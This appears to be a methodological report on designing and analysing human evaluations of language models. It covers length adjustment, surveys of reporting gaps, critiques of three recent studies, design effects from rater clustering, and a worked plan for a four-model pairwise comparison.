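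Some of the disagreement comes from comparing figures that measure different things. Hu and colleagues criticise AlpacaEval's own regression adjustment for length because it departs from human judgment. It gave GPT-4's concise answers a win rate of 35 per cent, while people gave them 11 per cent. But people judged the answers at their actual lengths, and the adjustment estimates the win rate at equal lengths. The two figures should differ if length affects people's votes, so the gap alone doesn't show that the adjustment is wrong.

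| Estimate | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Unadjusted win rate | Which model's responses do people prefer as they stand? |
| Regression-adjusted score | Which would they prefer at equal length and formatting, if the fitted effects are right? |
| Win rate in selected matched pairs | Which do they prefer on prompts where both models write about the same amount? |
| Win rate against length-matched references | How does a model compare with a reference written to a similar length? |
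| Effect of changing the length | How much does a longer version of a response gain or lose? |

A company that will use a chatbot exactly as supplied needs the unadjusted win rate, if its customers share the raters' tastes and someone checks the facts separately. A researcher who wants to know whether a new model reasons better will find an adjusted score or a matched comparison more useful.

Organisers who can choose the prompts can take the simpler route of asking every model for a letter of at most 100 words. This removes most of the difference in length before anyone votes, and it requires no assumption about why raters like long responses. However, the result applies only to letters of that length, and it doesn't measure how well a model judges how much to write.

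## What published evaluations report about their designs

Surveys of published human evaluations have mostly counted raters and prompts. Few have recorded how organisers assigned raters to prompts and models, although this determines which differences between raters and between prompts cancel out when models are compared.

### What the surveys counted

*Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 284 papers from computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025, all of which had people judge fairly long generated texts, such as summaries, stories or dialogue. The review checked each paper for 20 details that matter for repeating a study, and more than half the papers gave seven or fewer.

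Papers that gave the number of raters used a median of three. Samples ranged from 10 to 23,040 items, with a median of 170. Raters compared outputs in pairs in 22 per cent of papers and gave yes-or-no judgments in 26 per cent. Only 9 per cent of papers gave a standard error, standard deviation or confidence interval for the human judgments. None used a power analysis, which calculates how many judgments a study needs to detect a difference of a given size.

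With the hypothetical variances from the theory section, the standard error is 0.194 when three raters all judge two models on the same 170 prompts. That is almost as large as the true lead of 0.2 in that example. Steen and Markert found that summarization papers from 2017 to 2019 used few raters and that few of them used suitable statistical tests.

Mei and colleagues counted an item as reported if a paper gave any information about it, so the gaps in reporting are probably larger than their figures. They also coded only the first human evaluation in each paper. In a trial on five papers, three of the coders agreed with the two lead authors on 81 per cent of yes-or-no questions, so the percentages are approximate.

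The list of questions didn't cover the order of responses, blinding, whether all systems answered the same prompts or whether the same people judged every system. The survey therefore can't show how common pairing, blocking and counterbalancing are. For example, it doesn't show how many of the 22 per cent of papers with pairwise comparisons randomised which side each response appeared on.

*Hierarchical Evaluation Framework* (Bojic, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 173 papers from 2019 to 2023 and found that only 24 (14 per cent) specified a method against order effects. Even this figure may overstate the use of counterbalancing, because the review lists having several people judge the same item among the remedies. However, some researchers may have randomised the order without reporting it.

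Bojic and colleagues also repeat earlier advice that limiting an evaluation to one judge per system is enough to avoid order effects. Following this advice means giving up blocking by rater.

Blinding is also poorly documented. *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* (2024) covers 142 studies, of which 29 per cent described a blinded evaluation and 14 per cent an unblinded one. Most of the rest gave no information.

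*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from papers published between 2018 and 2025. It found that reporting had improved over time, but that papers still often omitted raters' training, pay and agreement, especially when the task was to evaluate a model.

### Three recent designs

In *Response drift across frontier large language models*, Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026) had 47 people score ten models' answers to 62 questions. The raters used a scale from 1 to 5, based on how closely an answer matched a reference written by experts.

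*The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (Singh, Eyasir and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of giving a model its instructions. In one part of the study, people judged 30 pairs of stories. The same model wrote both stories in a pair for the same task, but received all the instructions at once for one story and over five to nine turns for the other.

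In *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of professional work, experts compared the work of seven models with that of human professionals (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). The tasks came from 44 occupations, and each expert judged work from their own occupation.

| | Aledhari and colleagues | Singh and colleagues (30 pairs) | Patwardhan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired | All models answered the same questions | Same task and same model in each pair | All models did the same tasks and faced the same human work |
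| Blocked | Every rater scored every model | One rater judged both stories in a pair | One grader judged both sides of a comparison |
| Balanced | Latin-square order | Random order | Order not described |

Aledhari and colleagues had the most complete design, but each rater collected the answers they scored. Raters pasted all 62 questions into the ten models' websites, saved the answers, and later scored them with the model names removed. They may have remembered which model wrote which answer. Each rater also judged a different set of answers, so when two raters disagreed about a model, the cause may have been differences in the answers rather than in the raters' judgment.

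The order was probably not perfectly balanced either, because 47 raters cannot be divided evenly among ten sequences. If each rater kept to one sequence, seven sequences had five raters and three had four. The resulting bias should be small.

Aledhari and colleagues called eight of the ten models, which had similar average scores, statistically indistinguishable. Their tests treated each model's 62 question averages as a separate sample, even though the eight models' scores were strongly correlated across questions (0.85 to 0.95). Llama 4 Maverick was 2.8 percentage points closer to the references than ChatGPT. Judging by the published intervals, that lead is about 1.2 standard errors if the scores are treated as separate samples and 3.0 if they are paired by question, even at the lowest correlation. The eight models may therefore differ, though a separate equivalence test suggests that the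 gaps are below five points.

For the two best models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, the correlation was only 0.12, so pairing gains little there.

The 30-pair study had the narrower purpose of checking an automated judge against people. The automated judge agreed with the human verdict in 63 per cent of pairs on how well the stories followed the instructions, and in 40 per cent on writing quality. Only one person judged each pair, so the study can't show how often two people would have agreed. In so small a sample, random ordering can also leave one version appearing first more often than the other. The margin of error would be 18 percentage points if the 30 votes were used to test which version people prefer.

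In another part of the study, three raters each scored both stories in 50 other pairs. Their agreement was very low, with an alpha between 0.04 and 0.23 depending on the quality scored. Stories written from complete instructions still scored 0.53 points higher for structure (95% interval 0.31 to 0.74). Singh and colleagues computed this interval by resampling the pairs but not the raters, so it indicates how these three raters would score other stories, not how other raters would score them.

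In GDPval, each model did 220 tasks three times, and three graders compared each result with the single piece of human work available for that task, giving 1,980 comparisons per model. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6 per cent of them. If the human work for a task was poor, every model benefited. This effect largely cancels out when models are compared with each other, but not when they are compared with people.

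Patwardhan and colleagues don't explain how they assigned graders to models. If different experts judged different models, an expert who disliked machine-made documents would have lowered the scores of only the models they judged. The graders weren't shown the models' names, but a document's style could reveal which model wrote it. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, for example, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. The researchers also ran the models in different settings, using Claude through its ordinary interface and giving OpenAI's models web search and a code interpreter.

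### A plan for four models

Suppose an organiser wants to compare four models side by side, which gives six pairs. Twenty raters each receive 12 prompts that no other rater has, and judge all six pairs of responses to each prompt. That makes 72 judgments per rater and 1,440 in total, or 240 for each pair of models.

Every vote compares two responses to the same prompt, and every rater judges every pair of models equally often. To balance positions, each rater sees each pair six times in each order. The organiser can divide a rater's prompts at random into six sets of two, toss a coin to set the order of each pair on the first prompt in a set, and reverse all six orders on the second. For every rater, each model then appears on the left in half of its comparisons.

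If two models are equally good and the votes are independent, the 95% margin on a win rate of 50 per cent is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{240}}=0.063$$

or 6.3 percentage points. But each rater casts 12 of the 240 votes on a pair, so the votes form clusters. Let $V$ be the variance of one vote, $m$ the number of votes per rater on a pair, and $r$ the correlation between any two of them. The variance of a rater's total consists of $m$ variances and $m(m-1)$ covariances:

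$$mV+m(m-1)rV=mV\,[1+(m-1)r]$$

The factor in square brackets, called the design effect, is how many times larger the variance is than it would be with independent votes. With $m=12$ and $r=0.05$, it is 1.55, so the 240 votes are equivalent to about 155 independent ones, and the margin grows to 7.9 points.

Even a correlation of 0.05 represents a considerable difference in taste. If A and B are equally popular overall, it implies a standard deviation of 11 percentage points in individual raters' long-run win rates for A.

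In the table, the number of raters varies, while the votes per pair stay at 240 and the correlation stays the same. The last column uses the larger multiplier that a t-test requires when there are few raters, instead of 1.96.

| Raters | Prompts each | Design effect | Margin, usual multiplier | Margin, t multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80 | 4.95 | 14.1 | 30.9 |
| 5 | 48 | 3.35 | 11.6 | 16.4 |
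| 10 | 24 | 2.15 | 9.3 | 10.7 |
| 20 | 12 | 1.55 | 7.9 | 8.4 |
| 40 | 6 | 1.25 | 7.1 | 7.3 |

With three raters, the median in the survey by Mei and colleagues, the study could detect only an overwhelming preference. Even with 20 raters, it would have only about a one in four chance of detecting a true win rate of 55 per cent, which is roughly the gap between the first and fifteenth models on Arena in November 2026. An organiser who expects gaps of that size needs several times as many votes, preferably from new raters.

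The correlation between a rater's votes has to be guessed before the votes are collected. If it is 0.2, the margin of error for 20 raters is 11.3 points. Clustering matters less on public platforms, where most people vote only a few times. On Scale AI's platform, about 60 per cent of participants made three or fewer comparisons. Three votes per person with a correlation of 0.05 give a design effect of only 1.1.

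Comparisons that share a prompt can also form a cluster. GDPval has nine comparisons per task for each model. If results within a task had a correlation of 0.3, a figure chosen for illustration, the design effect would be 3.4, and the margin of error on 1,980 comparisons would rise from 2.2 to 4.1 percentage points.

### Reading the same response three times

In this plan, each response appears in three of a prompt's six comparisons. A rater who notices that B's letter asks for £6,000 instead of £600 will probably hold this against B all three times. The margin for a single pair of models doesn't change, because each prompt contributes only one vote to it. But any figure that combines several pairs is less certain than it would be with the same number of independent votes.

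If the four models are equally good and each rater's six votes on a prompt follow a consistent ranking, model A is equally likely to win none, one, two or all three of its comparisons. The variance of its number of wins is then 1.25, compared with 0.75 if the three votes were independent. The ratio of 1.67 is the design effect for groups of three votes with a correlation of one third. It raises the margin of error on A's overall win rate, based on 720 votes, from 3.7 to 4.7 points, before any allowance for raters' tastes.

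The same problem affects a Bradley-Terry ranking. The comparisons with C and D would add as much information about A against B as another 240 direct votes if all votes were independent, but only about as much as 48 if raters rank consistently. Software that treats the 1,440 votes as independent will therefore give margins of error that are too narrow. The analyst can avoid this by resampling whole raters, each with all 72 votes, and refitting the ranking each time.

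Organisers can also have raters judge only two pairs per prompt, such as A against B and C against D, so that they see each response once. Each rater then needs 36 prompts to supply the same 72 votes, and reads three times as many different responses. Organisers can instead show all four responses together and ask for a ranking, which requires less rereading but means balancing four positions instead of two.

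If the organiser keeps all six comparisons, it may help to let raters change earlier answers, as Zouhar and colleagues did with translators, because one version can reveal a mistake in another. Storing both the first and final votes would show how much the later comparisons influenced the result.

The repetition provides a check on the raters. Without ties, a rater's six votes on a prompt can form 64 patterns, 24 of which give a consistent ranking. Someone clicking at random would produce a consistent ranking on 37.5 per cent of prompts, so a rater close to that figure either isn't reading carefully or can't tell the responses apart.

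### What a report of the study should state

Mei and colleagues argue that the essential details of an evaluation fit into a short passage. For this plan, it might read:

Twenty native English speakers, recruited through Prolific and paid £12 an hour, compared four models. Each rater received 12 prompts of their own, drawn at random from a public collection of user requests. Each model answered every prompt once, at its default settings. Raters saw two responses at a time, without model names, and chose the better one or a tie. They judged all six pairs for each prompt, in random sequence, and saw each pair of models six times in each order. The margins of error come from resampling raters.

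The exact model versions, the dates and the full instructions can go in an appendix. The results should include the number of votes and the win rate for each pair in each order, so that readers can see any position effect. They should also include the number of ties and missing votes, the correlation between votes by the same rater, and the typical length of each model's responses. With six pairs each tested at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false positive can reach about one in four, so readers need to know whether the analyst corrected for this.

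The study can't report agreement between raters because no two raters judged the same prompt. It would look worse on a checklist than a study in which three people judged the same 100 items, although its estimates would be more precise. The study could report agreement if every rater also judged two shared prompts, which would be left out of the win rates. This would add a sixth to the work.
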